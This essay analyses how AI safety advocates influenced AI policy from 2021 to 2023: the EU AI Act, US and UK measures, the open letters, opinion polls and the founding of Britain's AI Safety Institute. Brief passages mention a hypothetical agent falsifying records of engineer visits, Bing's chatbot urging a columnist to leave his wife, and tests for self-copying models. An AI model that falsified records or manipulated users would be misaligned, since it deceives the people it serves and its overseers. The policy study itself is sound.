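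Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the Council's decision to leave the hard questions to the Commission to intense lobbying by large technology companies. The American government also sent a paper meant to influence the Council's position. The technology sector spent €97 million on lobbying the EU in 2021. Of the meetings on AI that members of Parliament declared between 2019 and 2022, 56% were with industry and 13% with civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory is a critic of these companies, and the order of events alone does not prove that lobbying caused the decision, but the Czech change matched what the companies wanted. The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act* lists among its key documents a letter on general-purpose systems that campaigners sent out in October 2022. The Council did not change its provisions after the letter.

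Warnings from the AI companies do not explain the French articles either. Shortly before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI was telling the EU to regulate applications rather than the underlying technology.

Lawmakers could hardly have avoided making some decision about general-purpose AI, since nobody could enforce the high-risk duties without knowing which company had to meet them. The Slovenian draft shows that they could have decided in the developers' favour. Advocates probably made the French reversal somewhat more likely, or made it happen sooner, but the surviving evidence is too limited to support a stronger conclusion.

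### American and British policy

Washington had no comparable bill. At the start of 2021, a new law required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, to write a framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST circulated drafts in 2022 and published the final version in January 2023, too soon after ChatGPT's release to have been much influenced by it. The framework is voluntary. Most of it covers topics such as reliability, bias and privacy, but in one passage NIST advises developers to stop work safely where "catastrophic risks are present".

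In October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out five principles, including protection from discrimination by algorithms and the chance to deal with a human instead of a machine. It was not legally binding and did not discuss catastrophic risk. The advocates behind it were mainly concerned with civil rights and privacy, and had worked for years on automated decisions in policing, housing and hiring. Without the AI safety organisations, American AI policy might have looked much like the Blueprint.

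Three days after the Blueprint, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Unlike the other two measures, these restrictions were binding. They concerned severe harms, including the design of nuclear weapons, but the danger they addressed was China's military, not accidents or a loss of control. They also set limits on chip performance, so American officials were already treating computing power as something a government can measure and restrict.

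Advocates deserve some credit for the chip controls. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had published detailed research on where China's chip industry depended on foreign suppliers, and its founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House in 2021. But the US government had been cutting the Chinese company Huawei off from chips since 2019, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Without CSET, it would probably still have imposed controls, though perhaps later or less precisely aimed at AI.

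The British government made the clearest official statement about catastrophic risk in its National AI Strategy of September 2021. It promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's that pursues goals its makers did not intend. It also asked officials to work with defence experts and researchers on preventing catastrophes. "Non-aligned" is a term used by AI safety researchers, so someone in government had been reading their work or meeting them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank concerned with extreme risks, had published recommendations on AI three months before the strategy.

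That is nearly conclusive evidence of where the idea came from. But even if the advocates had got their sentence into an official document, it committed Britain to very little and had not yet led to a policy. The strategy did not set up a body to test models, and in July 2022 ministers proposed leaving AI to existing regulators without a new law.

GPT-3 was news and advocates were active in all three places, but only the EU was writing binding rules for general-purpose AI. The EU differed mainly in having a broad AI bill open for amendment when people began to worry about these systems.

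### What the advocates had built

By 2022 the safety organisations had money and staff but few policy victories. Their oldest academic base was Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012, and the Centre for the Governance of AI grew out of the Oxford institute in 2018.

The largest regular funder was Open Philanthropy, which mostly gave away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It gave $55 million to start CSET in 2019, and in 2021 it began paying for fellowships that placed technology specialists in Washington. That year Vitalik Buterin, a creator of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency that brought in about $665 million. This was nearly six times what the technology sector spent on lobbying the EU in 2021, though the institute could not have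 gained much influence with it before the August consultation.

The FTX Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was another large source of money. By September 2022 it had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November amid allegations of fraud, nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many safety organisations lost grants they had expected, and the collapse badly damaged the reputation of the wider movement they belonged to.

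Insiders disagreed about whether they had proposals ready for a policy window. Some complained that the community was helping people into positions of power without knowing what they should do there. The complaint is partly fair, since no government had received a complete plan for regulating frontier models, but parts of one existed. In their 2021 submission, more than a year before ChatGPT, Clarke and colleagues asked for a European database of AI safety incidents and suggested adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. They also wanted the EU to be able to add items to its public register of AI systems, such as the computing resources used to train each one.

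### Would anyone else have raised catastrophic risk?

Some members of the AI safety community credit it with more than shaping specific clauses in laws. They argue that without the community, language models would have arrived with hardly anyone asking whether they could cause a catastrophe.

One version of the argument is a "quiet" alternative history in which the safety community never forms and neither DeepMind nor OpenAI exists. Investment grows more slowly, and in 2025 language models spread through back offices as dull but profitable software. When an automated agent at a telephone company learns to close complaints by recording engineer visits that never happened, the company apologises and its suppliers sell better monitoring. Regulators respond case by case, for example by requiring a human to review certain decisions in transport. Nobody considers what more capable systems might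 do until businesses already depend on them.

The policies of 2021 and 2022 give this story some support. Officials worried about AI without the safety community's help, but mostly about discrimination, privacy and faulty products. Catastrophe caused by AI itself appears only in a sentence or two of the British strategy and a passage of the NIST framework.

The story is weak evidence, though, as its supporters concede. It leaves out the advocates and the leading AI companies, and assumes that prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never became concerned. It therefore changes far more of history than a baseline that removes only the advocates in 2023. The worry is also older than the organisations, since Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue the wrong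 purpose.

Before ChatGPT, many people in the AI safety community thought that governments would not respond usefully to AI risk, whatever happened. Some later admitted that they had been too pessimistic, because new models alarmed many people who had never shown an interest in the subject. If the models could do that by themselves, advocates were less necessary than the timeline of earlier work implies. But the newly alarmed people could turn to existing books, institutes and arguments, so we cannot infer from their reaction what they would have concluded without them.

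It is also unclear whether the world would have had more time without the AI safety community. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and safety-minded researchers there helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI later used that method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Supporters of the quiet timeline reply that somebody would eventually have discovered the value of larger models, and that because chips would have been cheaper by then, progress would have been faster and the world would have had less warning.

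## ChatGPT, the open letters and the rise in public attention, November 2022 to mid-2023

ChatGPT was a free website where anyone could type a question and get a fluent answer. In the six months after its release, AI became a regular subject of front pages and parliamentary hearings, and well-known scientists and company leaders warned that AI might wipe out humanity. Some of this attention came from new products and some from efforts organised by advocates.

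| Date | Event | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | Release of ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| 14 March 2023 | Release of GPT-4, a more capable model | OpenAI |
| 22 March | Open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Future of Life Institute |
| 29 March | Article in *Time* calling for a shutdown of AI development | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Early May | Departure of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, from Google to warn about AI | Hinton |
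| 16 May | Senate testimony by Sam Altman, who asks for licensing of the most capable models | OpenAI |
| 30 May | One-sentence statement on extinction | Center for AI Safety, with company leaders and scientists as signatories |

More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed the pause letter, according to Goudarzi (2023). Elon Musk signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not, and no leading company paused. The extinction statement had more than 350 signatories, including Altman, Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. It said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

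### Attention to AI and attention to catastrophe

People noticed ChatGPT at once. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, collected 3.8 million tweets that 1.6 million users posted mentioning ChatGPT between its release and 1 February 2023. About a fifth of these users first mentioned it in the first twelve days. The number of tweets fell in mid-December and rose again in January, after news of Microsoft's interest in OpenAI and of a paid version of ChatGPT.

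By late January 2023, 60% of Americans had heard of chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to a telephone poll by the Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023). In the same poll, 35% had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, up from 12% in 2015. Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world also rose, from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Because these are yearly totals, we cannot use them to separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the letters.

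Google searches on existential risk from AI, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, increased rapidly in the spring of 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT's release, and then fell back. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database for articles that used the phrase "existential risk" in connection with AI and found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. Coverage had already picked up around 2017, but Nerlich describes an explosion in 2023 and says the subject became a major talking point at the end of May.

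If ChatGPT alone had made people think of extinction, the two kinds of attention should have risen together. The delay suggests that something in the spring also mattered, but it does not prove that the pause letter did, because GPT-4 came out only eight days before the letter. In February, Microsoft had also released a chatbot for its search engine Bing that told a *New York Times* columnist it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. People could find that alarming without an advocate's help.

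### Public concern before and after the letters

Polls that asked the same question before and after ChatGPT's release are the best way to check whether the public's feelings changed. Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed 11,004 American adults between 12 and 18 December 2022 and found that 38% felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share had been 37% in November 2021, so it had barely changed about two weeks after ChatGPT's release.

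Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) put the figure at 52% by early August 2023. One of the centre's researchers told TechNewsWorld (2023) that a rise of 14 points in eight months was a "notable shift". Concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 points among those who had heard a little, so the rise was not confined to people who followed the news closely.

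GPT-4, both letters, Hinton's departure and Altman's testimony all came in the eight months between Pew's polls, so we need other polls to narrow down when concern rose. In Monmouth's poll at the end of January, 41% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, almost the same as the 42% in 2015. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation close to the AI safety movement, asked Americans in mid-April and again on 2 and 3 June how much they worried about AI in their daily lives. It estimated that 71% worried at most a little in April and 68% in June, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

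If these questions measure roughly the same feeling as Pew's, most of the increase came either between February and mid-April, when the Bing chatbot, GPT-4 and the pause letter came out, or after the first days of June. This dating is only a guess, because the three pollsters used different questions and methods. There is firmer evidence that the extinction statement of 30 May produced no sudden jump in everyday worry, even though Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with it.

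Many people evidently agreed with the statement without thinking much about the subject. When Rethink Priorities asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, and the median was 15%. A few very high answers raised the average to 26%.

Fear of extinction was also widespread before either letter. In Monmouth's January poll, 55% were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in 2015. The two polls don't show when in those eight years the rise occurred. People who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing, so it is doubtful that news about ChatGPT explains the rise.

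The pollster YouGov first asked a similar question in April 2023, when 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. This was after the pause letter, so the series cannot show whether the letter had any effect. Concern fell slightly to 43% in November 2023, according to YouGov (2023), and to 36% a year later, as MarketingProfs reported. YouGov (2025) reported a rise from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, and YouGov (2026) put the figure at 45% in a poll that ended on 2 April 2026.

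Other poll series changed direction at different times. Pew's overall figure has hardly changed since 2023 (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, Pew Research Center, 2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) has asked employed Americans three times whether they are concerned that AI may make their jobs obsolete.

| Share of Americans | Before 2023 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
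|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 37% (2021), 38% (2022) | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Same question, adults under 30 (Pew Research Center) | 31% (2021), 29% (2022) | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | – | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (December) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 45% (April) |
| Employed and concerned that AI may make their job obsolete (Quinnipiac University Poll) | – | 24% (May) | – | 21% (April) | 30% (March) |

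General unease rose once, in 2023, and stayed high. Concern about extinction was high in the month after the pause letter, fell over the next year and a half, and rose again in 2025. Worry about jobs rose mainly after April 2025. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who trust companies at least somewhat to use AI responsibly grew until 2025, when it reached 31%, and then fell to 27%.

Any fear of extinction that the 2023 letters added had therefore probably worn off by the end of 2024. Concern rose again between March and June 2025 without a statement of comparable prominence. YouGov's wording also makes its numbers hard to interpret, because people may say they are concerned about something they think very unlikely if it would be bad enough. In the 2026 poll, only 18% were very concerned about extinction, while 63% were very concerned about misleading fake video and audio.

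Public support for regulating AI predates both ChatGPT and the open letters. In early November 2022, a Harris poll for MITRE, an American research non-profit, found that 82% of Americans would support government regulation of AI. Politicians who wanted to regulate AI already had voters' support but lacked a reason to do it soon.

### What ChatGPT made people talk about

We can't infer what people think is wrong with AI from a rise in attention to it. As far as we can tell, the early discussion of ChatGPT had little to do with catastrophe. Rauchfleisch and colleagues used a language model to label each tweet as positive, neutral or negative about ChatGPT, and checked a sample by hand. The model's labels were right 87% of the time. They also worked out many users' occupations and countries from their profiles.

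About 51% of the tweets were neutral, 31% positive and 18% negative. People whose jobs require programming joined the discussion early, and those whose jobs require mathematics were more positive than others. Writers and editors joined later and liked ChatGPT less. On 10 December a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and authors and artists angrily replied that such tools were unethical and devalued their work.

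The discussion became more critical over the nine weeks. The researchers attribute this mainly to sceptical newcomers, because people who joined later were less positive on average. That evidence is indirect, since some early enthusiasts may also have changed their minds. Twitter's users were unusually interested in technology, and the data stop before GPT-4 and both letters. The study is still useful because it records reactions to ChatGPT from before the letters, and the objections it describes are about livelihoods, ethics and art.

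Monmouth's respondents had similarly practical concerns. In late January, 65% thought it very likely that students would use programs such as ChatGPT to cheat, and 78% thought it would be bad if AI wrote news articles. Even at Altman's Senate hearing in May, a warning about extinction led to a discussion of jobs. Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's own earlier description of superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and suggested that he might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Altman then addressed first in his answer.

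In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 articles that mentioned AI, of which 74 were mainly about it. Three academics, from economics, computer science and political science, divided the articles among themselves and recorded whether each article's core argument concerned no risk, a short-term risk such as racial bias in facial recognition, or a long-term risk such as human extinction.

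| Authors' affiliation | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 8 | 14 | 9 | 31 |
| Companies | 1 | 6 | 9 | 15\* |
| Companies and universities together | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4\* |
| Non-governmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 | 10\* |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 | 14\* |
| **All** | **11** | **31** | **32** | **74** |

\* The published rows do not all add up to their totals.

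The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023. Articles on short-term risk increased most, and those on long-term risk only modestly. None of the politicians, non-governmental organisations or computer scientists wrote about long-term risk. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers wrote most of the long-term articles, and one mathematician wrote four.

Neither simple explanation fits the Swedish evidence well. ChatGPT was available in Sweden, but it mostly led people to write about near-term problems. A few academics, rather than campaign groups, raised extinction on the opinion pages. At least one did so before the pause letter, in an article in *Göteborgs-Posten* on 18 February 2023 that accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette.

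The sample is small, and classifying authors by employer can hide advocacy. Max Tegmark, the physicist who initiated the pause letter, would count as an academic because he is a professor, but he is also the president of the Future of Life Institute. Editors also choose which opinion pieces to print, and their selection may differ from what officials were reading.

In Britain, people with links to the advocates' institutions had been supplying the press with the idea for years. The articles Nerlich found from before 2023 mostly quote the same few people, such as the astronomer Martin Rees, a founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and Musk. Hinton and Altman became prominent in 2023. Nerlich's search somewhat favours the advocates, because "existential risk" is their term and the search would miss articles that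 expressed fear of disaster in other words.

The letters made warnings of extinction harder to dismiss. On 30 March 2023, the day after Yudkowsky's article, a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about his prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and others in the room laughed. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement about the same danger. According to an article reposted by The Living Library, once-extreme views had become mainstream talking points and had the attention of world leaders.

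Some critics thought the attention to existential risk was a diversion. *Nature* argued in a June editorial that talk of AI destroying humanity suited the technology companies and hindered regulation of the harm AI was already doing. Google search data give little support to the fear that existential risk crowded out interest in present harms. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after the surge of interest in existential risk than in the months before it, though this may only reflect growing interest in AI generally.

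### Whether a calmer response was possible

People who work on AI safety disagree about how much of the change in 2023 they caused. Some attribute it to what AI could visibly do, and think politicians listened only once they could try the technology themselves.

Hinton is their best example. He did not belong to the advocates' organisations, and in May 2023 he said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Progress in the models had changed his mind. The company leaders' fears did not come from the 2023 campaigns either, since Altman had written about AI's threat to humanity in 2015.

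Others reply that ChatGPT could have reassured governments. It refused many dangerous requests, so companies could have presented it as proof that AI was easy to control, and the first international AI summit could have been about innovation. In this scenario, respectable scientists would have kept any doubts to themselves because nobody had organised a public statement for them to sign.

Some evidence suggests that informed people could react calmly. In June 2022, a Google engineer named Blake Lemoine told reporters that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and compared it to a bright child, but this was not very persuasive. Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile history of what it calls the year of AI panic, recalls that people were sceptical of the news and blames well-funded campaigners for what came later. The comparison with ChatGPT is imperfect because the public could not use LaMDA. A week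 after the extinction statement, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, though he respected the scientists who had signed.

Ng had followed the same technology as Hinton and drew the opposite conclusion, so the technology's capabilities alone do not determine how an expert responds. Their disagreement shows only that a government's conclusion could depend on which experts it asked, not that advocates caused the two men to differ. The open letters affected which experts governments asked by publishing long lists of worried ones.

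Attention to AI in the first half of 2023 would probably have been about the same without the advocates, because millions of people were using ChatGPT before either letter existed. Hinton and Altman would still have talked about severe danger in May, so the idea of catastrophe would have reached newspapers and legislators. But it would probably have reached them more slowly, as the opinion of a few individuals, and journalists could more easily have reported it only as a disagreement between Ng and Hinton.

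### Whether the extinction statement was advocacy or a lab statement

The pause letter is easy to classify as advocacy because an advocacy group organised it and the heads of the three leading AI companies did not sign it. The extinction statement is harder to classify because an advocacy group wrote it but the heads of those companies signed it. Whether we count it as advocacy can change how important advocates appear in everything that followed.

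Suppose that in mid-2023 the chance of some government setting up a testing body within a year was 30% if nobody warned about extinction. If scientists and advocates had published the statement without company leaders, the chance would have been 32%. If company leaders had issued warnings separately, without an organiser, it would have been 36%. With the joint statement it was 40%. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the classification:

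| Way of counting the statement | Advocates' credit | Companies' credit |
|---|---|---|
| As advocacy only | 10 points | 0 |
| As a lab statement only | 0 | 10 points |
| As both, removing each side in turn | 4 points | 8 points |
| As both, using the Shapley value | 3 points | 7 points |

The Center for AI Safety's statement is hard to classify as either advocacy or a lab statement. It is hard to believe that Altman would have kept quiet without the Center, since he had testified two weeks earlier. But it is also doubtful that the companies would have produced the same text and list of names by themselves, since they were competitors, and scientists such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio might not have wanted to sign something written by an industry.

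The 4 points are the relevant figure for the counterfactual baseline, which removes only the organiser. The real figure depends on how much more a joint statement accomplishes than separate warnings do. It also depends on whether the companies would eventually have arranged a joint statement themselves, which only their private correspondence could show.

Advocates chose the wording. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said they used "risk of extinction" because "existential risk" can mean different things to different people. *Columbia Journalism Review* reports that the signatories kept to twenty-two words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it. Hendrycks told the *New York Times* that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message.

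The statement was so brief that it proposed no testing body, reporting rule or compute threshold. It could have made a later measure more likely or brought it forward, but it cannot be the origin of any measure's content. It also did not give company leaders their first hearing, since they had already met Vice-President Kamala Harris at the White House on 4 May and Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, on 24 May, six days before the statement appeared.

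## The British taskforce, the Bletchley summit and the safety institutes, 2023

At the start of 2023 the British government wanted more AI and few new rules for it. A white paper at the end of March left AI to existing regulators. In that month's Budget, the government promised nearly £1 billion for a supercomputer and other computing power for British developers, as STV News noted in *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. In April ministers added £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, the world's first government body for testing frontier models. Sunak had also hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of AI.

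### From building British AI to testing everyone's

The government changed the taskforce's job repeatedly in seven months, and again in 2025.

| Date | Name | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | Building British capability in foundation models, with safety as a further aim |
| June 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce, now with a chair | Safety research ahead of the summit |
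| September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | Hiring researchers who could evaluate the risks of frontier models |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | Testing models before and after release, for harms from bias to loss of control |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute | Testing for serious risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but no longer for bias |

Ministers first wanted "sovereign capabilities", a national ability to build foundation models, according to Carter in *Chair of UK Gov's Foundation Model Taskforce Announced*. By November they had separated that goal from safety. The new institute took over only the safety research, while the technology department kept the work on national capability and on using AI in public services, according to Markson (2023) in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*.

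The April plan for the taskforce is the closest thing to a record of how ministers responded to ChatGPT before they had heard much from advocates. Within five months of ChatGPT's release, they had committed £100 million, mainly to help Britain compete. The pause letter, published in March, may have influenced them, but nothing in the plan resembles what the letter asked for.

The form of the taskforce also came from inside government. Ministers modelled it on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce, whose chair could make decisions quickly, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

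### What happened in Downing Street on 24 May

Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10 Downing Street on 24 May 2023. In the fullest account, TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), two people with knowledge of the meeting said that Sunak surprised his visitors by turning from economic opportunities to risks. He wanted to know why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

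The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement makes that comparison, and all three men signed it. But the Center published it on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak cannot have meant the pause letter, which none of the three had signed and which does not mention pandemics or nuclear war.

Sunak may have known of an advance copy of the extinction statement. The Center had to collect signatures before publishing, so the three company leaders could have signed by the time they met him on 24 May, and one of them or an adviser could have told him. There is no sign of this in the records from the time. The joint statement issued that day, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks from disinformation to "existential threats" but does not mention a declaration. On 30 May, Sunak spoke of the extinction statement as news, telling broadcasters that people would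 be concerned by the reports and that he had met the company leaders the week before.

The most likely explanation is that TIME's sources, speaking more than a year later, merged two events that Sunak had mentioned together. A message or briefing note from before 24 May that quoted the extinction statement would disprove this. The sources also placed his invitation to the summit and the companies' promise of early access to models in this meeting, but the joint statement includes neither, and the government announced both in June. Either the meeting settled more than the participants disclosed, or the sources attributed several weeks of negotiation to one afternoon.

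The joint statement shows that Sunak and the company leaders were already discussing existential threats before the Center published anything with the leaders' names on it. Hassabis, a government adviser on AI, also briefed Sunak at some point in 2023 on whether AI posed such a threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). The companies therefore did not need an advocacy group to arrange access to the prime minister.

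Sunak gave his account of the meeting to the *New York Times* in an interview that The Star republished as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He recalled the three men saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them, with profound implications for government, jobs and national security. He may have had a reason to remember them as candid, because in 2025 he sought clearance for a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic, according to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025).

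But while in office he had given a similar reason for acting. When he announced the institute on 26 October 2023, he argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of the risks, according to *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*. He also said that people need not lose sleep over extinction and that some experts thought it would never happen.

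This is good evidence that lab statements were a cause. However, The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) reports that the warning Sunak quoted that day was the extinction statement, so he was citing the companies' authority for words that advocates had written.

The *New York Times* article traces the institute to the meeting of 24 May. The taskforce and its funding were already a month old by then, so the meeting cannot have led to them, though it may have prompted the decision to have the taskforce test other people's models.

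### What the companies agreed to

Sunak announced at London Tech Week on 12 June that the companies had promised "early or priority access" to their models. Officials then had to work out what that meant.

British officials first asked the companies for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would have let them examine a system directly instead of only asking it questions. The companies refused, partly because other governments would have demanded the same. TIME reported that officials dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

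The testers also worried that if they ran their tests on company computers, staff could watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. The companies agreed not to log the tests or ask individual testers who they were. In return, the testers did not enter classified information. They asked about a harmless virus, for example, because a model that can give detailed laboratory advice on one virus can probably give it on a dangerous one.

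The terms stayed close to what the companies would accept, which fits the explanation based on lab statements. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the need to stay on good terms with the companies is hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system.

A voluntary testing body also suited Sunak. Computer Weekly reported that in his October speech he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and offered government testing instead. The institute needed no Act of Parliament and imposed no duties on business, so a government that had just decided against a new regulator could set it up without reversing that decision. This makes the institute easier to explain without crediting advocates than a binding law would be.

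### Who designed and staffed it

The people who made the main decisions came mostly from politics, business and the civil service. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who chaired a government research agency, helped design the taskforce in the spring of 2023 and led the negotiations at the summit, according to TIME. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, led the work on the summit and on setting up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. He had been a special adviser in the education department.

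The choice of Ian Hogarth as chair probably did most to turn the taskforce towards safety. He was an investor and an early backer of Anthropic, and sold his stake after joining the taskforce. He had recently written an article in the *Financial Times* calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like" AI. After his appointment on 18 June, he publicly invited safety researchers to get in touch, saying he had £100 million to spend on AI safety, according to *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*. No advocacy group employed him, so he would still have been available, with the same opinions, if advocates had been absent only from 2023 onward. But advocates may have recommended him to Downing Street, and a record of who did so would be valuable evidence.

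Advocates are much more visible among the staff and partners. When Hogarth arrived, the technology department had one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reports that Clifford and Hogarth both gave Rajkumar much of the credit when he left. Eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), the team included people who had worked at the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, as well as at DeepMind and Microsoft.

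The taskforce's partners included ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. ARC Evals looked for signs that a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, joined the advisory board, alongside Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In October the taskforce recruited Jade Leung from OpenAI, where she had led work on governance. She had earlier helped run the Centre for the Governance of AI, and later became the institute's chief technology officer.

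Critics saw these ties as a conflict of interest. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation by the journalistic non-profit The Citizens, describes links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that had funded much of the work on AI safety. It reports that David Krueger, a Cambridge academic on the taskforce, had received about $2.3 million from the movement's funders, and that Christiano had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. It also says that Hassabis had invested in Entrepreneur First, the company Clifford co-founded, and cites a Politico story on the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak.

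The investigation establishes the links but not their effects. The government announced Krueger's and Christiano's roles in September, after it had founded the taskforce, called the summit and appointed Hogarth. Their appointments therefore cannot have caused those decisions, though advocates could have lobbied for the decisions privately. Krueger and Christiano could still influence what the taskforce tested for.

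Few proposals written before the decisions match them closely. In 2021 Jess Whittlestone, one of the Cambridge academics who wrote to the European Commission that year, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published a plan for governments themselves to measure and monitor AI systems. Amodei used nearly the same phrase when he welcomed the institute, calling "government capacity to measure and monitor" AI models critical, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The similar wording suggests that Anthropic had kept the idea, but not that Sunak got it from Anthropic. The plan also wasn't purely the advocates' proposal, since Clark worked for an AI company.

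The taskforce's place in government more clearly matches an outside recommendation. The Tony Blair Institute's *New National Purpose* recommended that the taskforce report directly to the prime minister, and when Hogarth became chair he reported to both Sunak and the technology secretary. The institute is a general think tank, so this is evidence of outside influence on the taskforce but not of influence by the safety organisations.

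### The summit and the American institute

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November. Besides the declaration, it produced an agreement that governments would test new models, a plan for further summits, and a scientific report on AI risk led by Bengio. Gill (2023) judged in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that two weeks earlier these results would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible.

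Sunak had announced his institute on 26 October, a week before the summit, as the first in the world. On the summit's opening day, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced that the United States would create one too. Vice-President Harris gave a speech on American AI policy away from the summit to get more press attention. Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that the Americans had "cut across the summit". Raimondo told delegates that countries had to cooperate but "we will compete as nations". The next day, the British government announced a partnership between the two institutes.

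TIME lists the United States among the countries that emulated Britain. The six days between the British and American announcements were too few to plan an agency, and Biden had signed an executive order on 30 October that already assigned NIST work on testing AI, so the American government would probably have tested models in some form without Britain's example. It almost certainly took the name from Britain, and the summit gave it a reason to announce an institute that week. Officials from the two countries had probably discussed their plans beforehand, so the dates of the announcements don't establish who had the idea first.

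### Why Britain moved first

ChatGPT was news in every rich country, but by the end of the Bletchley summit only Britain and the United States had announced a safety institute. Japan announced one in December. Canada's minister welcomed the British institute, and the German government said it was "interestedly taking notice" of it. Canada had two of the most prominent scientists worried about AI, Hinton and Bengio, but did not open its own institute until November 2024.

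By then other countries were already copying Britain's institute. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung counted ten equivalents in an international network in *Our First Year*. The count depends on what qualifies. Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) names only seven institutes founded after Britain's: the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. Australia was a founding member of the network but opened its centre only in 2026, after Leung had visited to meet government leaders. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China founded institutes after the network began, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*.

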